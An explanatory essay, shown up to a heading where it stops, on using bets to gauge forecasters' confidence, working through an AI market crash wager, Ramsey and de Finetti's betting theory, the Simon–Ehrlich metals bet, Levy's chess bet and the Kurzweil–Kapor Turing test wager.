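# Betting as a test of forecasters' confidence, from Simon and Ehrlich to wagers on AI timelines

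## What a bet can say about a belief

In a bet on a forecast, two people who disagree about a future event agree beforehand how to tell whether it has happened, and whoever is wrong pays the other. Scientists, economists and commentators have long made such bets during public arguments, usually proposing them with some version of "put your money where your mouth is". LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI with a culture of betting, gives the usual argument for the practice: someone who is offered a bet against their stated belief should either accept it, since their belief implies that it makes money on average, or revise the belief until the bet no longer looks profitable.

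The challenge conflates three questions: whether the forecaster means what they say (sincerity), what probability they actually give the event (confidence), and whether the event happens as forecast (accuracy). A forecast can turn out right even if the forecaster sincerely but only weakly believed it, or privately doubted it and promoted it for attention.

Much of the recent demand for bets is directed at people who publish AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. These usually give a probability by a date, such as a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary.) Unless AGI comes early, such a forecast can go unchecked until 2040. By then its author may have revised it several times, and people may disagree about whether the systems of the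 day count as AGI. Even a clear outcome wouldn't refute a 50% forecast, since it allowed for both results. Meanwhile, the author can gain readers or influence from the forecast without risking anything. A bet makes the author risk money on it now, and also requires both sides to write a resolution criterion, the rule that decides who has won.

### Stake, odds and the break-even probability

A bettor's stake is what that bettor loses if the bet goes against them, and the odds are the ratio of the two sides' stakes. From the stakes one can work out the break-even probability, the probability at which the bet is worth nothing on average to either side:

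break-even probability = A / (A + B)

If the side backing an event stakes A and the side against it stakes B, the bet breaks even on average when the event's probability is A/(A + B). Someone who thinks the event is more likely than that should want to back it, and someone who thinks it is less likely should want to bet against it.

A bet from 2025 is a good example because both bettors also published their probabilities. That spring, in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) looked for someone to bet against an AI market crash. Marcus Abramovitch replied that he thought Remmelt was wrong and offered to make the claim measurable. By 8 May they had agreed that Remmelt would stake $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 and Abramovitch $25,000 against one, so the break-even probability of a crash was 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%.

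Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. By his own estimate, Remmelt had a 25% chance of winning $25,000 and a 75% chance of losing $5,000, for an average gain of $6,250 − $3,750 = $2,500. By Abramovitch's estimate, Abramovitch had a 96% chance of winning $5,000 and a 4% chance of losing $25,000, for an average gain of $4,800 − $1,000 = $3,800. Both expected to profit, although the bet only moves money from one of them to the other. Each bettor's expected gain equals the combined stakes ($30,000) multiplied by the difference between that bettor's probability and the break-even probability of 16.7%. Remmelt's probability was 8.3 percentage points above break-even, and Abramovitch's was 12.7 points below.

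### What counted as a crash, and how the bet stands

Remmelt's original post left the threshold open. It floated a 40% slump in venture capital investment, a 30% slump in subscriptions to language models, data centers unable to cover their debts, or simply a majority vote of readers. The terms the two men settled on concern revenue alone. A crash has happened if at least two of these hold:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has revenue below $1.6 billion in 2025 or in 2026.
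- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has revenue below $400 million in 2025 or in 2026.
- NVIDIA, the chip designer, has data center revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter from Q3 2025 to Q4 2026.

By mid-November 2026, none of this was close to happening. OpenAI's revenue between July and September was almost three times that of a year earlier, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That implies more than $3.3 billion for the same quarter of 2025, so the third quarter alone exceeded the full-year threshold in both years. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, which draws on the company's amended filing for a stock market listing. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion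 for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A crash requires meeting two criteria, and the first two have already failed for both years, so Remmelt can no longer win, whatever NVIDIA reports next.

The bet is only indirect evidence about the AI market, because the bettors use revenue as a measurable proxy for the claim they actually dispute. It is also a demanding proxy for the side backing a crash. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,089% in 2025, which puts its 2024 revenue at about $386 million. The Anthropic criterion therefore required yearly revenue to fall back to roughly its 2024 level. Losses did not count, so the company's return to an operating loss, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, does not affect the bet.

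Remmelt's probability of a crash depended on how the crash was defined. In an August 2024 comment on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), he put the chance at 80% or more that AI investment would fall sharply and AI companies' shares would crash at some point in the next five years. He guessed 40% for a crash in 2025, with no exact criteria in mind, and added that he would go lower once particular measures decided the matter. He gave 25% for a crash that met the bet's criteria. These figures are compatible because they refer to different events, but only the last is the belief he staked $5,000 on. The bet cannot settle the 2024 forecast, which runs until August 2029.

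### An accepted bet gives a bound

If Remmelt had never published a probability, an observer could infer from his acceptance of the bet only that he put the chance of a crash above 16.7%. A person at 17% and a person at 95% would both take that side. Abramovitch's acceptance likewise shows only that he put the chance somewhere between zero and 16.7%. An accepted bet therefore gives a minimum probability for the person backing the event and a maximum for the person betting against it. Remmelt's 25% and Abramovitch's 4% came from what they wrote, and the bet is consistent with those figures but does not establish them.

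A bettor's own probability can be well above the break-even probability of the odds offered. Remmelt first offered to pay $3,125 if no crash came and to collect $25,000 if one did. He called these odds 1:7, but $3,125 is an eighth of $25,000, so by the ordinary definition they were 1:8, with a break-even of 11.1%. One reader objected that such poor odds suggested optimism about AI. Another replied that someone who thinks a crash fairly likely, and knows of people who think it very unlikely, should offer the most favorable terms those people will still accept. Remmelt agreed that he had done this. His guess for that year was 40%, more than three times the break-even of his offer. He later raised his stake to $5,000 for the same $25,000. Setting aside the changes in date and criteria, this raised the minimum probability implied by his offer from 11.1% to 16.7%, but it did not necessarily mean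 that he had become more worried.

A refusal can provide the other bound on a person's probability, but only if the person refused because of the odds. People also turn down bets because they lack the cash, dislike gambling or distrust the other party, and these reasons don't depend on how likely they think the event is. One reader interested in Remmelt's offer said he did not have $25,000 to bet, and also that he thought a fall in AI spending was quite possible.

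A bet is real evidence of sincerity, but its strength depends heavily on the size of the stake relative to what the bettor gains from being seen to bet. Someone who publicly warned of a crash while privately giving it a 10% chance would lose $2,000 on average by taking Remmelt's side (6.7 points below the break-even probability, times $30,000). That is a decent deterrent for most people, but not for someone who expects the publicity to be worth more than $2,000.

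The result is weak evidence about the forecasters' accuracy, because both men thought a crash was unlikely. Abramovitch gave a 96% chance of no crash and Remmelt 75%, so the outcome was only about 1.3 times as probable by the winner's estimate as by the loser's. A crash would have been much stronger evidence, since it was about six times as probable by Remmelt's estimate (25%) as by Abramovitch's (4%). One settled bet of this kind should change an onlooker's opinion of the two forecasters only slightly.

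### Ramsey and de Finetti: belief as a willingness to bet

In the 1920s, two people independently worked out how to get a number from a bet, rather than just a bound. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death at 26. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had worked out his version by 1928 and gave his best-known account of it in lectures in 1935, published as *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937). Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, calls the two definitions analogous and notes that Émile Borel had anticipated the idea in 1924.

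Ramsey took a degree of belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief. He had first considered whether it might be the strength of a feeling, but rejected this because people have almost no feeling about the things they are surest of. A bet is an action with stated odds, so one can measure a belief by proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds the person will accept. Ramsey thought betting was less artificial than it sounds, since anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that the train will run.

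Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, describes a procedure involving a psychologist and a subject. The subject names a number, his betting quotient, for some event. The psychologist then chooses the size of the prize and which of them will back the event. If the quotient is 1/6 and the prize is $30,000, the backer pays $5,000 and collects $30,000 if the event happens. The quotient is the break-even probability, and the subject has to choose it without knowing which side he will get. Gillies compares him to a share dealer, who will quote low if he knows the customer wants to sell and high if he knows the customer wants to buy. If the dealer doesn't know, his safest quotation is what he thinks the share is worth. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting interpretation and the problem of interference*, build the same condition into their definition of a fair bet, which is fair for someone only if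 that person would take either side.

According to the Ramsey–de Finetti theorem, a combination of bets can guarantee a person a loss if and only if their betting quotients violate the axioms of probability. For example, someone who names 60% for a crash and 60% for no crash can end up paying $60 for each of two tickets, only one of which will pay out $100, for a loss of $20. A bettor whose quotients are consistent in this sense may still be badly wrong about the world.

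In public wagers, nobody fills the role that the psychologist has in the thought experiment. The bettors know which side they want before they discuss terms, as Remmelt did, and each has a strong reason to shade the odds. A bet between real opponents therefore gives a bound on a bettor's probability rather than the single number that the thought experiment gives.

### What has to hold before odds become a probability

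Even the bound depends on assumptions about the bettor's circumstances. Ramsey and de Finetti recognized some of these assumptions, and the crash bet illustrates the rest.

- The stakes are small next to the bettor's wealth, though large enough to think about. Gillies gives the case of a man with savings of £500 who should not stake all of it on tomorrow's rain. Ramsey worried about the opposite failing, a "reluctance to bother about trifles". Large stakes can shift the numbers a long way. Imagine someone in Abramovitch's position with $30,000 in all, to whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same. That person should decline to stake $25,000 unless they put the chance of a crash below about 8%, not 16.7%.
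- Money is worth the same to the bettor whichever way the bet goes. Remmelt meant to pass any winnings to organizers who would press for restrictions on AI companies while a crash had weakened them. If a dollar were worth twice as much to him after a crash as without one, he would gain from the bet at any probability above 9.1%, and the floor of 16.7% would no longer hold. Forecasts of a transformed economy strain this assumption much further.
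- No delay separates the bet from the payment, or the delay costs nothing. Abramovitch stood to make 20% on his stake in some twenty months, and the proper comparison is with the opportunity cost, what the $25,000 would have earned elsewhere in that time.
- The loser will certainly pay. The chance that the loser can't or won't is called counterparty risk. Remmelt asked for proof that his opponent had $25,000 in cash, and some readers thought it foolish to trust a stranger on the internet with such a sum.
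- Neither bettor is using the bet as a hedge, that is, holding it because it pays when something else they own loses. An investor with a large holding of AI shares might back a crash at these odds while thinking it quite unlikely, much as people insure their houses.
- The resolution criterion is clear, and both sides read it the same way. The third criterion of the crash bet runs to "Q4 2026", and NVIDIA's fiscal years run about a year ahead of the calendar: the quarter that ended in October 2026 was the third of its fiscal 2027. On one reading the period had therefore closed by early 2026, and on the other it was still open that November. With revenue at more than twelve times the threshold the difference is harmless, but a closer result could have left two honest bettors each believing they had won.

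## Julian Simon against Paul Ehrlich, 1980 to 1990

The best-known bet on a forecast is the one that the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made in 1980 on the prices of five metals. Simon won, but people still disagree about whether he was right or merely lucky, and about how relevant metal prices were to the two men's argument.

Ehrlich, who taught at Stanford, wrote in his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book made him a celebrity, and he appeared 20 times on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*, according to the public radio station WUTC (2014). He expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and make their prices rise steeply. Simon expected prices to fall in the long run. He granted that a shortage can raise a price for a while, but argued that a high price leads people to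 use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, until the material ends up cheaper than before the shortage.

Ehrlich had said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England "will not exist in the year 2000". Taken literally, his willingness to bet at equal stakes gave England at least a 50% chance of disappearing. Simon offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to take that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 on his belief that raw materials outside government control, including grain and oil, would not become more expensive in the long run. Ehrlich could choose any of these materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that its price, after inflation, would fall.

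### The contract and the check

Ehrlich accepted, together with two fellow scientists, John Holdren and John Harte. *Luck or insight*, a HumanProgress article by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who side with Simon, reports that Ehrlich's group agreed to bet $10,000. Simon then cut the sum to $1,000 because he cared about the principle rather than the amount, and the group complained. Their readiness to bet ten times as much is better evidence of their sincerity than the final $1,000, about $333 each.

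The contract dates from 6 October 1980. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten at the prices of 29 September 1980. On 29 September 1990 the bettors would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals' combined price had risen, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the price had fallen. The bet was void if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990.

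Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), compares the average prices of 1980 and 1990:

- Tungsten and tin each fell by more than 60%.
- Copper fell by around 20%.
- Nickel and chromium fell only slightly.

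The chromium figure varies by source. In other accounts of the bet, the price fell from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, a drop of about 40% after inflation.

In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. He enclosed no note, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice of *The Bet*, the historian Paul Sabin's book about the wager.

Accounts of the bet differ on how far the basket's price fell. Pooley and Tupy give 36%, while Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) gives more than 50%, perhaps because the $576 check was 57.6% of $1,000. The price changes for the individual metals support the lower figure, since they average to a fall of between 30% and 40%. The size of the check also fits a 36% fall if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices rose by about 59% over the decade, so a basket that kept pace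 with inflation would have cost about $1,590 in 1990. A basket 36% cheaper than that would have cost a little over $1,000, leaving a gap of about $570.

On this reading, the basket's price, before adjusting for inflation, was roughly the same in 1990 as in 1980. Nearly all of Simon's winnings therefore came from the bet's inflation adjustment.

### Betting on a price difference

In the bet on an AI crash, each side staked a fixed sum, however narrow the result. Simon and Ehrlich did not. Their payment grew with the change in price. If V is the 1990 price of the basket in 1980 dollars, then:

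payment to Ehrlich's group = V − $1,000

A negative result means Ehrlich's group pays Simon. If the basket had doubled in price, Simon would have owed $1,000, and if it had risen fivefold, $4,000. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 dollars, or about $1,590 in 1990 dollars, because a price can't fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), therefore treat the bet as Simon selling Ehrlich's basket short. A short seller sells something he has borrowed and has to buy it back later, so he loses more the more its price has risen by then.

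A bet like this breaks even when the average of the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, is $1,000, so there is no single break-even probability of a price rise. Someone who sees a 70% chance that the basket falls to $700 and a 30% chance that it rises to $1,900 has a weighted average of $490 + $570 = $1,060. This person should take Ehrlich's side, with an expected gain of $60, despite thinking that prices will probably fall.

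So Ehrlich's acceptance shows that he expected the basket to become more expensive on average, and Simon's shows that he expected it to become cheaper. Ehrlich's acceptance doesn't put even a lower bound on the probability he gave to a rise, or show how large a rise he expected. He had warned of steep increases, but someone who expected an average increase of 1% should have signed the same contract. The bettors could have tested the stronger claim by measuring the difference from $1,500 instead of $1,000. Ehrlich's group would then have profited only if real prices rose by more than half, so their acceptance would have shown that they expected an average rise of more than 50%.

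Simon's open challenge is better evidence of his confidence than the contract he signed, because the challenge let his opponent choose the material and the date. He had to assume the opponent would choose well, so the offer made sense only if he expected prices to fall for nearly any raw material over nearly any period, or if he valued the publicity more than the money. Still, the economist David Henderson notes in Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet* that Simon always admitted he could lose.

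### Whether Simon would have won in other decades

Several researchers have rerun the bet with other dates. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) took U.S. Geological Survey prices for the same five metals, adjusted them for consumer price inflation, and simulated a new bet starting every year from 1900. Each bet was split equally among the metals by dollar value, as in the original. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets that ended by 2008, with an average return of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 bets lasting 25 years, with an average return of 15%. The decade he bet on was one of the 15 worst for his side, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

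The 99 results are not fully independent. A bet that starts in 1980 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1981, so one long boom, such as the rise in metal prices after 2000, gives Ehrlich many consecutive wins. The data cover fewer than eleven separate decades. McClintick and Emmett, whose 2005 article Kiel and colleagues set out to extend, had looked only at the ten decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins. Ritchie also compared separate decades but scored each metal separately, and found that each man would have won about half the time.

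Pooley and Tupy get a result in Simon's favor by dividing each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the working time needed to buy it. By this measure, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019, with an average return of 2.22%. When they apply the war clause, counting Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars along with the two world wars, 73 bets remain, and Simon wins 69.9% of them. However, their measure favors Simon because wages rose much faster than consumer prices over the period, so a metal can keep its price relative to other goods and still take far fewer working hours to buy. Working time is a reasonable measure, and may even be closer to what Simon meant by abundance, but he and Ehrlich had agreed to adjust for consumer prices.

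Under the contract's terms, the odds for Simon's side of the bet have been roughly even, or a little worse. His victory in 1990 owed a lot to luck and something to Ehrlich's choices. Emmett and Grabowski find that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a basket carefully constructed from what people knew in 1980.

Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials and the end date, and the theory he was defending concerned the long run and made no special claim about 1980. That would be an odd way to time the market, though a commenter at Econlib (2008) argued that Simon had recognized the commodity boom of the 1970s and bet on its end. Simon's side could have done badly with a later start date. Henderson offered the economist Paul Krugman a version of the bet in 1997 and got no reply. When a reader pointed out that Henderson would have lost heavily by 2007, he replied that it depended on the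 items Krugman picked, but that the reader was probably right if oil had been among them.

The result was some evidence for Simon's theory but far from proof, as made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose Ehrlich's theory implied a 70% chance that prices would rise over the decade, and Simon's a 40% chance. The fall in prices was then twice as likely under Simon's theory (60%) as under Ehrlich's (30%). An onlooker who had thought the two theories equally likely should have become about 67% confident in Simon's.

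### The fifteen bets Simon refused

After winning, Simon offered to bet again for $20,000. In May 1995 he challenged environmentalists in the *San Francisco Chronicle* to bet on whether "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse. Three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied in the same newspaper with an offer to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends. They would win each bet if its trend was worse in 2004 than in 1994.

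Econlib reprints the full list. Ehrlich and Schneider predicted higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide, more ozone near the ground, and more sulfur dioxide from Asia. They predicted declines per person in fertile cropland, soil, rice and wheat, firewood in developing countries, and fish from the oceans. They also expected smaller tropical forests, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts, and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

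Unlike the 1980 contract, these were even-money bets with fixed stakes, so accepting one would have shown that Simon thought the trend more likely than not to go his way. He refused all fifteen, saying it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and his opponents had then asked to bet on the weather, the track or the officials.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, in *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), examined his reasons and worked out who would have won. They attribute three objections to Simon:

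- He thought that governments caused many environmental problems, either by interfering in markets or by failing to secure property rights, so a worsening trend did not necessarily count against free markets.
- He expected pollution to rise while a country industrialized and to fall once it grew rich. A bad decade was compatible with that.
- He wanted to bet on human welfare itself. He named mortality, life expectancy, calories, food prices and deaths from skin cancer among the measures he would accept, though he never turned them into a formal offer.

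On the terms of the original offer, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon would have lost $10,000 overall on the twelve decided bets. With more recent data in place of the 2004 figures, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain. AIDS deaths, for instance, rose steeply up to 2004 and then fell. On his own list of measures, Simon would have lost only on skin cancer. The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes the appraisal at length in *Truth Serum*, reports that life expectancy at birth was 68.7 years in 2004, 2.6 years more than in 1994, and had reached 72.6 by 2018. Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, rose by 7% between 1994 and 2004.

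The choice of measure mattered most clearly for food. A reader of Econlib checked the rice and wheat bet against United Nations production figures. Between 1992–1994 and 2002–2004, rice production fell from 96.5 to 93.2 kilograms per person and wheat production from 100.1 to 93.6, so Ehrlich and Schneider would have collected their $1,000. Over roughly the same years, the calories available per person rose because people were eating more of other foods.

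Critics took Simon's refusal as a loss of nerve. For most of the list this is unfair, because he could expect the trend to continue and still believe that people would live longer and eat better. Cropland per person shrinks whenever the population grows faster than the area farmed, and people who can afford gas or electricity stop burning wood. A bet needs two people who expect different results, and on many of these trends Simon and Ehrlich expected the same one. His refusal to bet on AIDS deaths is harder to defend, because they are a direct measure of welfare, the kind he had asked for, and he would have lost.

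Caplan, a strong advocate of betting, argues that the prospect of losing money led Ehrlich to drop his predictions of famines and England's collapse and offer fifteen mild ones instead. The list is equally consistent with Ehrlich and Schneider picking trends they were nearly sure to win on and leaving out their more extreme beliefs. The offer therefore doesn't show whether Ehrlich had given up those beliefs.

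### What metal prices could test

Metal prices were only a proxy for the dispute about population and scarcity. Ehrlich's claim about population implied a higher price for tungsten in September 1990 only if more people meant more demand, supply failed to keep up, the shortage raised prices, and all of this happened within ten years and in the five metals chosen. Kiel and colleagues list other things that move commodity prices: business cycles, political upheaval in producing countries, cartels, speculation and expectations of inflation. Any of these could have decided the bet without any change in how scarce the metals were.

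Lawn (2010) raises a more basic objection in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*. He argues that the price of a resource reflects its scarcity relative to other resources, not how much of it is left. If he is right, the world could have been running down its stocks of all five metals while their prices fell, and a longer bet would have had the same flaw. He calls both men unskilled and says Simon was lucky.

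Ritchie objects mainly to the length of the bet. Simon's and Ehrlich's theories both concern the long run, and Simon's original challenge used that phrase, yet they agreed on a decade. Simon's theory allowed for temporary spikes, so he could have lost in 1990 and still held to it. Henderson points out that betting on the long run is difficult in practice because the bettors may not live to pay or collect. Simon died in 1998, before even a twenty-year bet would have ended.

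Long-run prices do favor Simon. According to Ritchie, the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals are not much different today than in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Pooley and Tupy calculate that the working time needed to buy the basket fell by 87.2% between 1900 and 2019. More than a century of data is much better evidence against imminent scarcity than a $1,000 bet on one decade, and anyone could have examined most of that data without betting.

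Ehrlich later wrote that he and his colleagues had considered renewable resources more important than metals but went along with the bet anyway. This is a weak excuse, since Simon had offered him any raw material, including grain. Ritchie finds it puzzling that Ehrlich, who wrote mostly about food, picked metals. Caplan finds it comical to agree on a measure in advance and then, after losing, claim to have really won. He has a point about the narrow forecast, because Ehrlich's group chose the five metals expecting large price increases and was wrong about all five. But a bet only commits the bettors to pay by its measure, which may not fairly summarize everything they believe. Bets on AI that use benchmark scores as a proxy have the same weakness.

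Ehrlich's direct predictions are better evidence of his accuracy as a forecaster than the bet, because they can be checked without a proxy. He had said that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Reason reports that the death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and that the share of people in developing countries without enough to eat fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

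### How the bet was remembered

Losing did not change Ehrlich's mind. "The bet doesn't mean anything," he said, as quoted by Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972). He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says on the way down that all is well so far. In the same column, Meadows describes a $100 bet that a skeptic named Ellsaesser lost to the climate scientist James Hansen within six months, when 1990 set a temperature record on all three of the measures she mentions. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed.

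Simon also kept his general theory after losing a bet on a raw material. In 1996 he bet $1,000 with David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would fall over the next five years. He paid in 1997, four years early, because he now expected the price to stay above its 1996 level, which it did.

The metals bet became a standard anecdote, though hardly anyone remembers the timber bet. Kiel and colleagues found the metals bet in most environmental economics textbooks. John Tierney's article about it in *The New York Times Magazine* in December 1990 cast Simon as the hero and Ehrlich as the villain, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*. Sabin's 2013 book, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Book Review* (2013), presents the wager as standing for a "collective gamble on the future of humanity and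 the planet", although the two men had bet on something much smaller.

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Reason's obituary called him the leading false prophet of environmental doom and retold the bet as an example of his overconfidence. Down To Earth's *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms* described his warnings as overstated but at least plausible when he made them. In December, Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for calling him a visionary. Her complaint was less about metals than about the tribute's failure to mention that he had favored pressing India's government to sterilize men who, in his view, had enough children.

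## Two long wagers on machine intelligence: Levy's chess bet and Kurzweil against Kapor

Twelve years before Simon and Ehrlich signed their contract, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer program would beat him at chess within ten years. Four AI researchers eventually took the other side. Levy won the bet in 1978, and in 1989 a program beat him 4–0. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. That bet appears to still be open, with about three years left. Both bets turned a forecast about a long trend into a question about one date, and the second also locked up the bettors' money for 27 years.

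### A handshake in Edinburgh

Levy describes his bet in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). In August 1968 he was 23 and the Scottish chess champion. Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, had invited him to a workshop, and at a party there Levy played a friendly game with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy lost, and said he was sure that within ten years a program could beat Levy. Levy had easily beaten a program from the early 1960s a few weeks earlier, and he thought McCarthy didn't realize how difficult chess was. He offered to bet £500, a figure he says he picked arbitrarily, not expecting McCarthy to accept. McCarthy called across the room to Michie, who asked for half the bet. They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and never wrote anything down.

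Levy then added to the bet whenever he could:

- Seymour Papert of MIT came in for £250 about a year later. He first offered to bet on five years instead of ten, which Levy turned down as unfair to him.
- Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, came in for another £250 in the early 1970s.
- Michie doubled his own share to £500 in about 1974, which brought the total to £1,250.

The equal stakes show only that Levy thought he would probably stay unbeaten and that the researchers thought he probably wouldn't. The size of Levy's first stake is more informative, since it was more than half the £895 he earned a year at the time. Someone with £1,000 in all, to whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same, should stake half of it at even odds only if they are at least 63% sure of winning. Papert's first offer suggests that he gave a program a better than even chance by about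 1974. Michie's extra £250 is harder to interpret because he also made a side bet that any program that beat Levy would be one Michie had helped to develop, so he may have been betting partly on his own future work.

### Wrong about the date, right about the direction

Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The deciding match began in Toronto on 26 August 1978 and ran into September. His opponent was Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program running on a mainframe. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* records that Levy drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth and won the fifth, for a score of 3½–1½. Some accounts give 4½–1½, which does not fit these games.

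McCarthy had predicted a program that "can beat you", and in one sense he got one almost on time. Chess 4.7 won a serious game against Levy within days or weeks of the deadline. An earlier version had already beaten him at blitz, a much faster form of chess. Levy won the bet because everyone came to understand it as requiring a program to win a match. The terms weren't in writing, so the bettors were lucky that nobody argued a single game was enough.

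The Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints a letter of February 1979 in which Levy reported that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki had not paid and would not respond properly to calls and letters. Levy had therefore risked £1,250 to collect £1,000. If he had foreseen this, his break-even probability of staying unbeaten would have been 1,250 / 2,250, or 55.6%, instead of 50%.

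Levy won a second, five-year bet in 1984 by beating a program called Cray Blitz. He and the magazine *Omni* then offered a $5,000 prize for the first program to beat him, of which he put up $1,000. Deep Thought won it in London in December 1989 by beating him in all four games. Peter Jansen, who operated the program, recalls in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* that bookmakers had strongly favored Levy. Levy said he had expected to lose.

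The researchers had allowed ten years for something that took a little over twenty-one. They may have been off by slightly more than that suggests, because Levy had not played seriously for more than ten years and made a lot of blunders. But programs had begun to beat grandmasters, who were stronger than Levy, about a year earlier, so he could hardly have held out much longer even in good form.

Levy's own long-range forecasts were worse than theirs. In 1973 he wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right, with little more than a year to spare. He also speculated that no program would earn his own title of International Master before the end of the century, and said an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In 1996 he offered to "stake my life" on the world champion, Garry Kasparov, being able to beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that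 match 4–2 and lost the rematch in 1997.

The bet tested none of this. Someone who expected a program to beat Levy in 1979 and someone who expected it never to happen should both have taken Levy's side in 1968, and both would have won the same amount. McCarthy's side was eleven years too early, but it would have lost the same amount if it had been a century too early. A sliding payment like Simon and Ehrlich's could have measured the size of the error. For example, McCarthy could have agreed to pay £50 for every year after 1978 that Levy stayed unbeaten.

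Levy's bets on a chess endgame illustrate the same point on a smaller scale. In 1974 he bet the programmers of a system called CHAOS $100 that within a year they could not make a computer play rook and pawn against rook correctly. They paid, admitting that they had not even been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, of the Soviet program Kaissa, staking a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and lost about a year later. His opinion of computers had hardly changed between the two bets, and he won the first mostly because of when he made it.

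### Kurzweil against Kapor

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, each trying to seem human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Turing left open how long the conversation should last and how expert the judges should be, so anyone who bets on the test has to settle those details first.

Kapor argues that a computer lacks the understanding of human experience and emotion that such a conversation draws on. He writes in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that to pass, it would have to communicate at least as competently as a person. Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain and build programs that could think like people. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) lists stakes of $20,000, with $10,000 from each man. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil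 Foundation if Kurzweil does.

The two men's rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are far more demanding than most versions of the test. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human participants, whom the judges must not know even by reputation. Each judge then interviews all three humans and the computer by text message, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. Anyone may lie about their life, so the computer can invent a childhood. To pass, it has to meet two conditions:

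- At least two of the three judges declare it human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, fill two of the committee's seats and jointly choose the third member. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, appoints someone to represent his views. The bet can therefore be settled even after both men have died, which deals with Henderson's complaint about bets on the long run.

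A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't say how many the computer has to pass, and this gap could decide the result. If a machine has a 20% chance of passing each trial, and the trials are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three but less than a 1% chance of passing all three. Even a perfect imitator would meet the first condition only about 84% of the time if each judge picked one of the four candidates at random as the machine. The committee can fill in the details, so its third member may affect the outcome as much as a year or two of technical progress.

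### Five-minute tests and two-hour tests

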